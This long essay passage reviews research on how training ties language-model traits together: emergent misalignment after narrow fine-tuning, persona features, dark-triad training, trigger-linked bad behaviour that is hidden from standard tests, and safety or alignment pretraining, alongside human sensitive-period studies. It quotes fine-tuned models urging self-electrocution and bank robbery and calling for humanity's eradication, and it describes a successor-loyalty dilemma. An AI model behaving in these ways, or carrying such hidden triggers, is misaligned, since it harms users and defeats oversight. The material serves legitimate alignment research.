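To show that models learn from such descriptions, researchers need correlations that word meanings alone would not predict. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave several models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations between questionnaires closely followed the human ones, with an *R*² above .89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. Predictions based on similarity of meaning did substantially worse, so the models had evidently learned something beyond the overlap between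 words. But *R*² measures only how well the pattern matches, and it would be just as high if every correlation in the models' answers were twice the human one.

Models may have learned some of this from psychology papers, which report such correlations. A study published in August 2026 partly avoids this problem by using new questions. Researchers had GPT-4 write questionnaires based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook. According to IT Edge News' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds*, the model accurately predicted how the answers would correlate before anyone had given them. Its training data could not have included results for those questions, though it may have covered similar ones.

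People know a good deal about these correlations too. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two general-purpose models, predicted them better than most laypeople and most academic experts. But the experts' median predictions were more accurate than either model's.

A better test would use pairs of traits whose names suggest the wrong answer. Anxious people tend to be less conscientious, even though a worrier sounds like a careful person. Cooperative players were no more likely than others to pay to punish unfairness, though both behaviors sound virtuous. A model that relied on the meanings of the words, or on whether the traits sound good or bad, would tend to get both pairs wrong.

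Descriptions of real people can also misrepresent which traits go together. Journalists and biographers rarely write about someone of average honesty and average kindness. If they prefer people who are very good or very bad in every respect, good traits will go together more closely in print than in life. The link will look weaker if they prefer contradictions, such as the charming swindler or the murderer who was gentle with his dogs. Writers also have likes and dislikes, and may credit a friend with virtues they have never seen him show.

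### What authors reveal about themselves

A man's forum posts can show that he is irritable even if he never says so. If irritable people also tend to be careless, their posts may contain more insults and more spelling mistakes, and a model could learn that the two go together without reading a description of anyone's personality.

There is good evidence that writing reflects personality. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that predicted people's Big Five scores from their conversation and writing, and others that found recognisable signs of personality in social media posts. A study covered in PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024) inferred traits from what people wrote to a chatbot. The inferred scores had a factor structure comparable to that of ordinary questionnaires, but some traits were harder to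 tell apart.

Whether language models pick up trait covariation this way during pretraining is less certain. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues start from the assumption that training text contains "sediments" of its authors' personalities. The studies above also set out to measure traits, whereas a model in pretraining gets passages from countless authors, often with too little from any one of them to show that person's traits clearly.

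This route also gives most weight to the people who write most. If one forum member posts 1,000 comments and 99 others post one each, that member writes 91% of the comments. Many of the differences between comments will then be differences between that person's good and bad days, which needn't follow the pattern found between people. Some traits, such as rudeness, also show in a short comment, while others, such as reliability, may never show in writing at all.

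### Heroes and villains

Good traits may go together more closely in fiction than in life. *Do Dark Personalities Prefer Dark Characters?* describes the typical hero as brave, conscientious and prosocial. Berry and Brown note that stock characters recur across media, cultures and periods.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all characters are heroes and half are villains. On both honesty and kindness, heroes average *d* above the midpoint and villains *d* below it, measured in standard deviations within each group. Suppose also that the two traits are unrelated among heroes and among villains. Across all characters, they will then correlate at

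*d*² ÷ (1 + *d*²)

The correlation is .20 when *d* is .5, .50 when *d* is 1, and .80 when *d* is 2. Suppose a model is trained on equal amounts of text about extreme characters, with a *d* of 2, and about real people, for whom the correlation is .20. If the averages and spreads are the same in both groups, the combined correlation will be .50, well above the real one.

It is unclear how much fiction exaggerates. In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues reduced characters from films, television and literature to six main archetypes. But a short list of types doesn't prove exaggeration, since psychologists also summarise real people with five or six factors. A better test would be to have the same people rate both characters and real acquaintances on the same scales.

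Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language model matches readers' impressions of fictional characters. They used 77.4 million ratings by volunteers, who placed characters such as Hermione Granger and Severus Snape on scales like "cowardly–brave". After filtering the data, they made a table of how the scales correlate across 2,000 characters. They then had Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, respond to everyday situations as characters from each end of a scale, and subtracted the model's average internal activity for one end from that for the other. They correlated these differences to make a second table, for 385 scales.

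The two tables correlated at .77. This match didn't depend entirely on text about particular characters. On 220 of the scales, the correlation was .64 when the prompts mentioned only traits, compared with .78 when they also named characters. The study covers only one model. Its human table records impressions of fictional characters, so it can't show that the model captures how traits go together in real people.

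The result also suggests that the model represents character on more than a single scale from good to bad, since its two main dimensions corresponded to social warmth and intellectual competence. Villains often have to be clever to threaten the hero, so even formulaic stories can teach a model that intelligence and kindness are separate.

A language model can learn which human traits go together without genes or a childhood of its own. If traits occur together in its training text, learning the association helps it predict the next word. But a model that has learned the association doesn't necessarily show those traits together in its own behavior, just as a novelist can know that cruel people often lie without being cruel or dishonest herself.

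## How training on text can tie a model's dispositions together

Fine-tuning changes which character a model portrays by default, and it can also change dispositions that never appear in the training examples. One explanation is that different behaviours share weights, and another is that the examples imply things about the speaker.

### Shared weights

Because a model uses the same weights for every subject, a step of gradient descent on one task usually changes the error on others. Suppose a step uses an example from task A, and call the step size η. The step moves each weight by −η times its slope for A. That movement changes the error on task B by about the movement times the weight's slope for B. Adding this up over all the weights gives

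change in error on B ≈ −η × (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where ∇L_A is the list of slopes for A and ∇L_B the list for B. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products.

Suppose a model has only three weights, and the slopes of its error with respect to those weights are 2, 1 and 0 for task A and 1, 1 and 3 for task B. Multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. With a step size of .01, a training step on A lowers the error on B by about .03, compared with .05 for A itself. If the slopes for B were −1, −1 and 3, the same step would raise the error on B by .03. If they were 0, 0 and 3, the error on B wouldn't change.

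A lower error on B means the model gives B's examples a higher probability. So if A's examples are insecure code and B's are harmful medical advice, a positive sum means that learning to write insecure code also makes harmful advice more likely. The sum is the same whichever task comes first, so a small step on either task has the same effect on the other. But the slopes change during training, so the formula can't predict where a long run will end.

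If the slopes for two tasks were unrelated, the positive and negative products would almost cancel. In a model with 8 billion weights, their sum would typically be about one 90,000th of its largest possible size. For a strong link, the two tasks must therefore share some of the model's internal processing. Researchers call a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity a feature, and a model may have one for sarcasm or for a malicious speaker. If replies about code and replies about medicine both depend on the malicious-speaker feature, any weight that strengthens it will affect both kinds of reply.

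Some evidence suggests that behaviours change together for this reason. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts. By one measure, the changes were more similar when the test prompt's activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts.

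### Evidence about who is speaking

The other explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model's predictions give a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious speaker is 50 times as likely as any other to slip a security flaw into some code. By Bayes' rule, each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

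- before training: 1 ÷ 99, or about .01
- after one example: about .5 (a probability of 34%)
- after two examples: about 25 (a probability of 96%)

Training on examples that suggest a malicious speaker also changes other traits the model associates with malice. If malicious speakers lie in 60% of their replies and others in 5%, the expected rate of lying rises from about 6% before training to 23% after one example and 58% after two, even though neither example contains a lie. If malicious speakers lied no more often than others, the rate would stay at 5%.

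Marks and colleagues also apply this reasoning to cases unrelated to morality. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then wrote that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training also made other nineteenth-century statements more likely.

The account also explains why the same bad code can have different effects. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it shows obedience rather than malice. In the calculation above, the factor of 50 would fall to about 1 and the odds would barely change. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, which adds such requests to the training prompts. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting models learn to write the code without becoming broadly harmful.

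The two explanations are compatible. Gradient descent can strengthen a feature that represents a malicious speaker, which can have an effect similar to calculating odds, even though no odds are calculated. Shared weights could also link behaviours that reveal nothing about character.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, all in reply to prompts unrelated to programming.

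In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to many other kinds of bad training data. In one example from OpenAI's summary of the research, they trained a model to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Broad misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded a model for giving wrong answers or writing vulnerable code.

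To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a scheming fictional witch. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original model, its replies became misaligned. Weakening it removed almost all the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but less of it in one trained on bad legal advice.

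This is good evidence that the feature is a cause, because the researchers changed it directly. But the method is blunt, and the altered models sometimes gave incoherent replies.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, the underlying study by Runjin Chen and others found such patterns for "evil", flattery and making up facts. Training examples, instructions and examples in a prompt can each strengthen or weaken these patterns, so fine-tuning seems to act on the same patterns as telling the model which character to play. The pattern for "evil" combines narrower features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

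### Looking for the sources of persona features

If fine-tuning strengthens features that already exist, those features must come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the kind of pretraining text that produces them. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned replies to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

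They picked 126 features that had changed during the bad training and seemed relevant, and strengthened each one in a well-behaved model. About a fifth caused misalignment. One, which is normally active when users ask for an "evil" assistant, made 62% of a model's replies misaligned, more than the bad training had. Features chosen at random had almost no effect. In another model, the three most powerful features produced different kinds of bad behaviour: megalomania, rigid views about gender, and rhetoric for mobilising a crowd. So there seem to be several harmful personas.

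Next, they searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. The models' training data is secret, so the pages came from a public collection that probably resembles it. The results included fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, sarcastic opinion pieces and fan pages about dark characters. The search shows which text activates a feature now, but doesn't prove that such text created the feature.

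Training on these pages did not produce coherent misalignment when they were rewritten as answers to questions with most of their human wording intact. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the replies were incoherent. But when another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, training on those produced misalignment rates of up to 11%, with few incoherent replies. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had a weaker effect.

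Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that examples in an assistant's style do this efficiently. This would explain why a model can be trained on many stories about villains without behaving like one. But the study can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

The results also show that gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule literally. If two bad examples can raise the odds of malice to 25 to 1, thousands should make it practically certain, yet most replies were still harmless. This may be because subtly harmful advice fits a speaker who is usually polite and only sometimes dangerous, or because small training steps never add up to the full update that Bayes' rule calls for.

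Part of the effect may come from weakening the good persona rather than strengthening a bad one. In the same experiments, features for refusing requests, empathetic language and being an assistant became less active. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in one misaligned model cut its misalignment rate from 23% to under 2%. But damage to earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also found emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training.

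Ordinary text can shift a model's answers to personality questionnaires. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining eleven copies of one model, each on a different mixture of text, such as legal or biomedical writing. Each copy ended up with a different Big Five profile. They attribute higher extraversion to text with many commands. Eleven models are too few to support a strong causal claim, since a correlation across them would have to exceed .60 to be statistically significant.

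### Training on questionnaires about dark traits

The dark-triad experiments test more directly whether traits change together, because Lulla and colleagues trained one trait at a time and measured the others. They took seven models and made eight versions of each, 56 in all. For each dark trait, they trained one version to give the darkest possible answers to a questionnaire and another to give the opposite answers. The other two versions combined all three traits. The researchers then gave every version a second questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The table shows how far the average scores rose above those of the original models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

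| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Psychopathy rose most, whichever trait the models were trained on. Even models trained on narcissism gained more in psychopathy than in narcissism. One reason is that the original models scored lowest on psychopathy, so it had the most room to rise. But the training clearly changed something broader than the target trait.

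Some of this may just be a habit of agreeing with nasty statements, so the other tests matter more. In moral dilemmas where causing harm is wrong by any common standard, the original models endorsed the harm 22% of the time, and those trained on all three traits did so 44% of the time. In three situations where a lie would benefit the speaker and hurt someone else, the average number of lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44. Honesty that would help another person hardly changed, falling from 2.41 to 2.31 out of three. Training on the opposite answers had the opposite effect, lowering the dark-triad scores from 2.73 to 1.89.

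The evidence that these changes resemble human dark traits comes from 318 people. It is weak for narcissism, because the researchers' statistical model predicted narcissism scores slightly less accurately than guessing the average for everyone would have.

### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn only that, but gradient descent may favour making it more malicious in general. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, which is how much the error changes per unit of movement in that weight. Suppose one weight controls general malice and another controls only bad medical advice, with slopes of 3 and 1. A step moves the first weight three times as far, and each unit of movement lowers the error three times as much, so the first weight accounts for nine tenths of the improvement. Pretraining could produce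 the steeper slope for general malice if malicious characters are common in text and people who are malicious only about medicine are rare.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule on one fine-tuning task. None of their strong runs behaved better outside the task while fitting the training data equally well. This is consistent with the argument, but there may still be a narrow solution that these schedules couldn't reach. Inoculation prompting shows that a different prompt can make a narrow change easier than a broad one.

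### Narrow training in good behaviour

Good behaviour may spread in the same way. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), using Mistral-7B, a small open model. They first trained it to be helpful without regard for safety, after which more than 90% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of this model on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 safe replies to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many subjects for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

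Another model had written the safe replies by criticising and revising unsafe ones according to one of four "constitutions", or lists of principles. One was based on judging actions by their consequences, one on strict moral rules, one on virtues, and one on the assistant serving and obeying humans.

All the narrowly trained copies became much safer on a broad test, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. Even the worst copy, trained with the obedient constitution on harassment alone, gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than before, though at least a third of its replies were still harmful.

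Much of this improvement could come from a single behaviour, refusal. A typical safe reply tells a would-be thief that stealing is illegal and declines to help. A model that learns to refuse one kind of harmful request may also refuse others, which lowers its harm score without making the model more honest or kind.

A second test partly addresses this. The researchers asked the copies whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Training on consequences made a copy agree more with utilitarian statements and less with strict moral rules, while training on rules did the reverse. A general habit of refusing wouldn't produce that difference. The results for the obedient constitution were less clear, and the original model already agreed with many statements about virtue. The test also measures only what a model claims to believe. To show that good traits cluster, researchers would have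 to train a model only in honesty, for example, and find that it also becomes kinder in situations where refusing isn't an option.

The constitution also affected how well the training spread. The virtue-based copy was the safest after varied training, but the consequence-based copy was the safest after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues think an ethical view spreads better if pretraining text represents it clearly, though they did not measure this.

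It may be easier to restore good behaviour than to create it. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced its insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* also found that misaligned models recovered almost at once, but traced most of the effect to a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the lengths were matched, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The paper studied different models, so OpenAI's result may still hold, but a rapid recovery doesn't by itself show that good character spreads easily.

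### Different models, different clusters

The broadest comparison so far shows that these effects vary enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

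An increase in deception from 60% to 80% of replies, for example, would count as .20 ÷ .40, or .50. The average change was .565 in the most susceptible model and .001 in the least. The most susceptible model also lost some general ability, which may have raised its score. The least susceptible model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it unchanged.

The behaviours did not always move together. In one small Google model, deception rose by .583 but flattery by only .005. In the most susceptible model, they rose by .641 and .438. Which traits go together depends on the model, just as it depends on the population in sticklebacks. Training on insecure code, which first produced emergent misalignment, increased discrimination but produced no misaligned replies to the eight standard questions.

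A single score for misalignment can hide such differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than .20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The score still tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of .84. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

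The effect depends as much on the training data as on the model. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two open models on advice written in the voice of an evil character, and other copies on advice that was merely wrong. The evil advice caused strong misalignment and the wrong advice almost none. But Vetter and colleagues made one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned by training it on bad advice. The results may conflict because Su and colleagues used different data and counted only clear malice or support for illegal or unethical acts as misalignment.

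Another explanation, on the persona account, is that wrong advice is evidence of carelessness as well as malice. If a careless assistant is ten times as probable as a malicious one before training, and both give wrong advice equally often, the careless one will remain ten times as probable no matter how many examples of wrong advice follow. A malicious assistant is more likely than a careless one to give advice that is subtly and consistently harmful.

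### Links that training can make or break

Some links have no obvious counterpart in human character. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models became misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences or on scatological answers. The persona account can be extended to these cases, since such answers may suggest a provocative speaker. It less easily explains work by Alex Cloud and others, which Vetter and colleagues cite, where one model's traits passed to another through data with no apparent connection to them. Shared weights are the more natural explanation there, since a reader could not recognise any sign of character in the data.

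Developers can also create links on purpose. Su and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples. Half began with an arbitrary cue and had a reply in a bad character, while the rest had no cue and a normal reply. The trained models showed the bad trait strongly when the cue was present and hardly at all otherwise. The experiment linked a trait to a word rather than to another trait, but a similar method might make a model honest only when it is also rude.

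Training can also weaken links, as inoculation prompting does. But a link that seems to be gone may only be hidden. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that after some remedies for emergent misalignment, models pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger.

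## Early and late experience: sensitive periods and the order of training

Upbringing is another cause on the sceptics' list, and its supposed effect depends partly on timing. Neglect, for example, may do more lasting harm to a baby than to an adult. A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which experience has unusually strong and lasting effects. Someone who starts a second language at fifteen may always have an accent, which suggests that learning pronunciation has a sensitive period. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* reserves the term "critical period" for a stricter case, in which some ability is permanently lost if input is missing or very poor at that age. Vision may have a critical period, since a baby with an untreated cataract may never see well with that eye, even after surgery years later.

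### How the brain's windows open and close

Biologists understand sensitive periods best in vision. If a kitten has one eye covered for its first few months, most cells in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, and the eye still sees very poorly after the cover comes off. Covering an adult cat's eye for the same length of time has little effect.

Inhibition, in which some nerve cells damp the activity of others, helps to start the sensitive period. The neuroscientist Takao Hensch and his colleagues studied mice that made too little GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. Covering one eye hardly changed these mice's visual cortex at any age, but diazepam, a sedative that strengthens GABA's effect, started the sensitive period even in adults. The period normally ends as inhibition matures further and a mesh of proteins and sugars forms around certain inhibitory cells. In adult rats,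 an enzyme that dissolves this mesh makes the visual cortex more changeable again. The brain therefore has mechanisms that limit learning and are separate from what it has learned, although experience affects their timing.

### Children who left Romanian institutions

The best evidence on social development comes from Romania, where many babies spent their first months or years in institutions with few caregivers and long periods alone. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go into foster care. The random draw meant that healthier or more appealing children were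 no more likely to be placed with a family.

The fostered children were more often securely attached to a caregiver and had higher IQ scores in early childhood. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that they were less irritable at 16, and *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* found that their brain activity had become more normal by the twelve-year follow-up.

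For attachment and IQ, the project's researchers reported the largest gains among children who moved before about age two. That cut-off is much less certain than the benefit of foster care. The project assigned children to foster care at random, but it did not randomize the age at which they moved, and dividing 68 fostered children by age leaves small groups. Many of the other children later moved to families too, which made the two original groups more alike and probably makes the benefits of foster care look smaller than they were. By about age 12, participants had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, an evidence map, rated all six of the project's reports that it covered as raising some concerns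 about bias.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted after the Romanian regime fell in 1989. The study did not use random assignment, but *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the children entered institutions at an average age of about ten days, too early for most disabilities to have been the reason they were placed there.

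Romanian children who left institutions within six months were largely unaffected. Among those who stayed longer, *Do natural experiments have an important future* lists autistic-type symptoms, attention problems, excessive friendliness with strangers and emotional difficulties that lasted into adulthood. Cognitive impairment did not last into adulthood. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, 64 of the children had spent less than six months in institutions and 101 had spent longer. Of those 101, 26 had shown a pattern of behaviour resembling autism.

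The adoptees in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* had spent an average of 12.5 months in institutions. That was about 4% of their lives when researchers saw them again at around 23, so the amount of bad experience doesn't explain why its effects lasted. But the study can't separate the effects of the deprivation's timing from those of its length. Nearly all the children entered soon after birth, so a child who left at 18 months had also endured about 18 months of neglect. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group who spent 18 months in an institution at a later age.

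Early deprivation can also make traits cluster, because it can raise the risk of several difficulties at once. It can't explain much of the clustering in ordinary populations, where it is rare. If 1% of people suffered it, and it raised both inattention and anxiety by one standard deviation, it would add only about .01 (.01 × .99) to the correlation between them.

Personality also keeps changing after childhood. In 2006, the psychologist Brent Roberts and his colleagues pooled 92 studies that followed people over time, and found that people tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable as adults, especially between 20 and 40. But how people rank relative to one another on a trait becomes steadier with age. So the human evidence suggests that most traits gradually become harder to change, rather than becoming fixed when a sensitive period ends.

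### Networks that did not recover from blur

Some artificial networks also have critical periods, even though they have no GABA. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs. They blurred the photographs at first, as a cataract would, and then trained the network on sharp ones for 160 epochs (passes through all the training images). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as for a network trained only on sharp photographs.

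This experiment has the same weakness as the adoption study, because a longer blur also ended later. Achille and colleagues therefore ran another in which the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. Timing clearly mattered even with the duration held constant, since the blur did the most harm when it began about 30 epochs into training and little or none when it began much later.

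By contrast, networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon caught up after the researchers corrected the problem. A network trained on upside-down pictures can still use the edges and textures it learned to detect, but one trained on blurred pictures never built the parts that detect fine detail. Even pure visual noise did less harm than blur, because noise gives a network nothing to learn, while blurred pictures train it to work without fine detail.

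If this carries over to language models, early gaps in basic concepts should be harder to repair than early bad habits. As described in the previous section, fine-tuning seems to work largely by strengthening or weakening features that a model already has. Making a model more honest this way may be more like turning the pictures the right way up than removing the blur.

### Late languages and overtrained models

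In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for critical periods in language models. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but adults who emigrate rarely forget their first. The researchers trained some models on two languages at once and others on one language and then the second, with the same amount of each.

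Unlike people, the models learned the second language about as well or better when it was introduced late, and they forgot the first once the training text no longer included it. This counts against the theory that successful learning inevitably ends the sensitive period.

The researchers could produce both human patterns by making the weights harder to change. After the first language, they added a penalty to the model's error:

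penalty = (λ ÷ 2) × the sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a weight's importance is how much the model's predictions depend on it. Suppose λ is 1 and the second language pulls on two weights with a constant force of 1. A weight with an importance of 10 settles 0.1 from its old value, while one with an importance of 0.5 moves by 2. With the penalty, the model keeps more of its first language and learns less of the second. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a language model doesn't develop the brain's brakes on learning unless somebody adds them.

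Networks can still become worse at learning in other ways. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on a very long series of different tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Resetting a few little-used units to random weights kept the networks learning. Chatbots usually go through only a few stages of training, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to them.

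A different problem is that very long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a model with a billion weights, including one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and another trained on 3 trillion. The second was better before fine-tuning but more than 2% worse on several standard tests afterwards. The researchers did not see this in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

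The model was harder to fine-tune because of something closer to fragility than rigidity. The longer it had trained, the more a change of the same size damaged what it already knew. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the error from 2.50 to 2.45, but raises the damage from fine-tuning from .05 to .12. The final error then rises from 2.55 to 2.57. This fragility is quite unlike the adult brain's resistance to change.

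### Good behaviour taught early or late

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to give a small model good habits from the start of its training. Their method, described in *Safety Pretraining*, was inspired by how children learn about violence and injustice at home and in class. They rewrote harmful passages in the pretraining text to explain the harm, and added moral lessons and refusals of harmful requests. They also marked harmful text with a warning tag, and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to get the tag.

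They then gave this model and an ordinary one the same safety fine-tuning, after which both rarely complied with harmful requests. After further training on school mathematics, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as before, and the safety-pretrained model complied with 8.4%.

Removing harmful text did not help. A model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. Adding rewritten harmful passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The tags produced the rest of the improvement. Like the network never shown fine detail, a model trained without harmful material may lack the concepts it needs to recognise a harmful request.

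Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tags only in fine-tuning. The rate after the mathematics was then about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. They conclude that late safety training is superficial. But the comparison can't show that the early timing made the difference, because pretraining also provided far more tagged text, and the model with late tags seems to have lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons.

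In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, to which they added about 1% machine-written documents. For some models, these documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for others, behaving badly. They then tested each model on dilemmas with one good and one bad option, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself.

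Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples and 51% for the one trained on bad examples. On questions that the documents did not cover, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and bad ones made no difference. All the models then received the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time.

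The effect of the good examples therefore survived fine-tuning, as well as further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the fine-tuning was poorly suited to overriding that effect, because its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing a chatbot, not an AI system seeking power or deceiving its developers. The added documents, by contrast, closely matched the test, with about 2,800 documents for each main question.

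The documents changed the models' general character much less. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary model, but their Big Five scores hardly differed. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences in dark traits. Early training on one kind of dilemma did not produce a whole set of good traits.

### What comes first, what there is most of, and what can't change

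The effects of pretraining could outlast fine-tuning because pretraining comes first, because it uses far more data, or because the model can no longer change by the time fine-tuning starts. People who compare pretraining to childhood often don't distinguish these explanations. Tice and colleagues' pretraining both came first and used nearly 140 times as many tokens as the main stage of their fine-tuning.

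They also varied when in training the documents appeared. Some models had them throughout pretraining, some only in the last 50 billion tokens, and some only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option when the prompt identified it only as an AI.

| Added documents | When they appeared | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
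| None | – | 45% | 41% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good examples | Last 50 billion tokens | 6% | 20% |
| Good examples | Extra billion at the end | 1% | 14% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples | Last 50 billion tokens | 67% | 47% |
| Bad examples | Extra billion at the end | 74% | 48% |

The number of documents did not determine the size of the effect. Models given the documents throughout received about eleven times as many as the others, but before fine-tuning, their behaviour had changed the least. The extra billion tokens at the end had the largest effect, perhaps partly because the added documents made up half of those tokens and so were much more concentrated.

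Adding the documents early did not help much either. The models in the "throughout" rows had the same share of added documents in their last 50 billion tokens as the models in the rows below them, so the two groups differ mainly in their earlier documents. Early good examples may have made the improvement more durable, since the rate after fine-tuning was 12% with them and 20% without. But models with early bad examples behaved better than models without them, at 27% compared with 47%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining worked like a deprived childhood.

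Tice and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model not to behave badly if it has already learned a lot about bad behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appeared before fine-tuning. Each condition also had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the methods of *Safety Pretraining* but started them at different points in pretraining. With the usual way of generating replies, models were often safest when the methods began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only harmless text before that. Starting at once worked best only when the model also used the warning tags to steer its replies. Because an earlier start also meant more safety material, these results suggest that neither starting early nor the amount of material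 was decisive. Models may need some general knowledge before lessons about harm are useful.

In simple gradient descent, recent text has more influence than earlier text. Suppose each step moves a weight 1% of the way towards the value that suits the current text. After 500 steps on different text, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the earlier influence remains. Early learning lasts if later text doesn't push the weights away from it, or if it changed what the network can learn, as the blur did.

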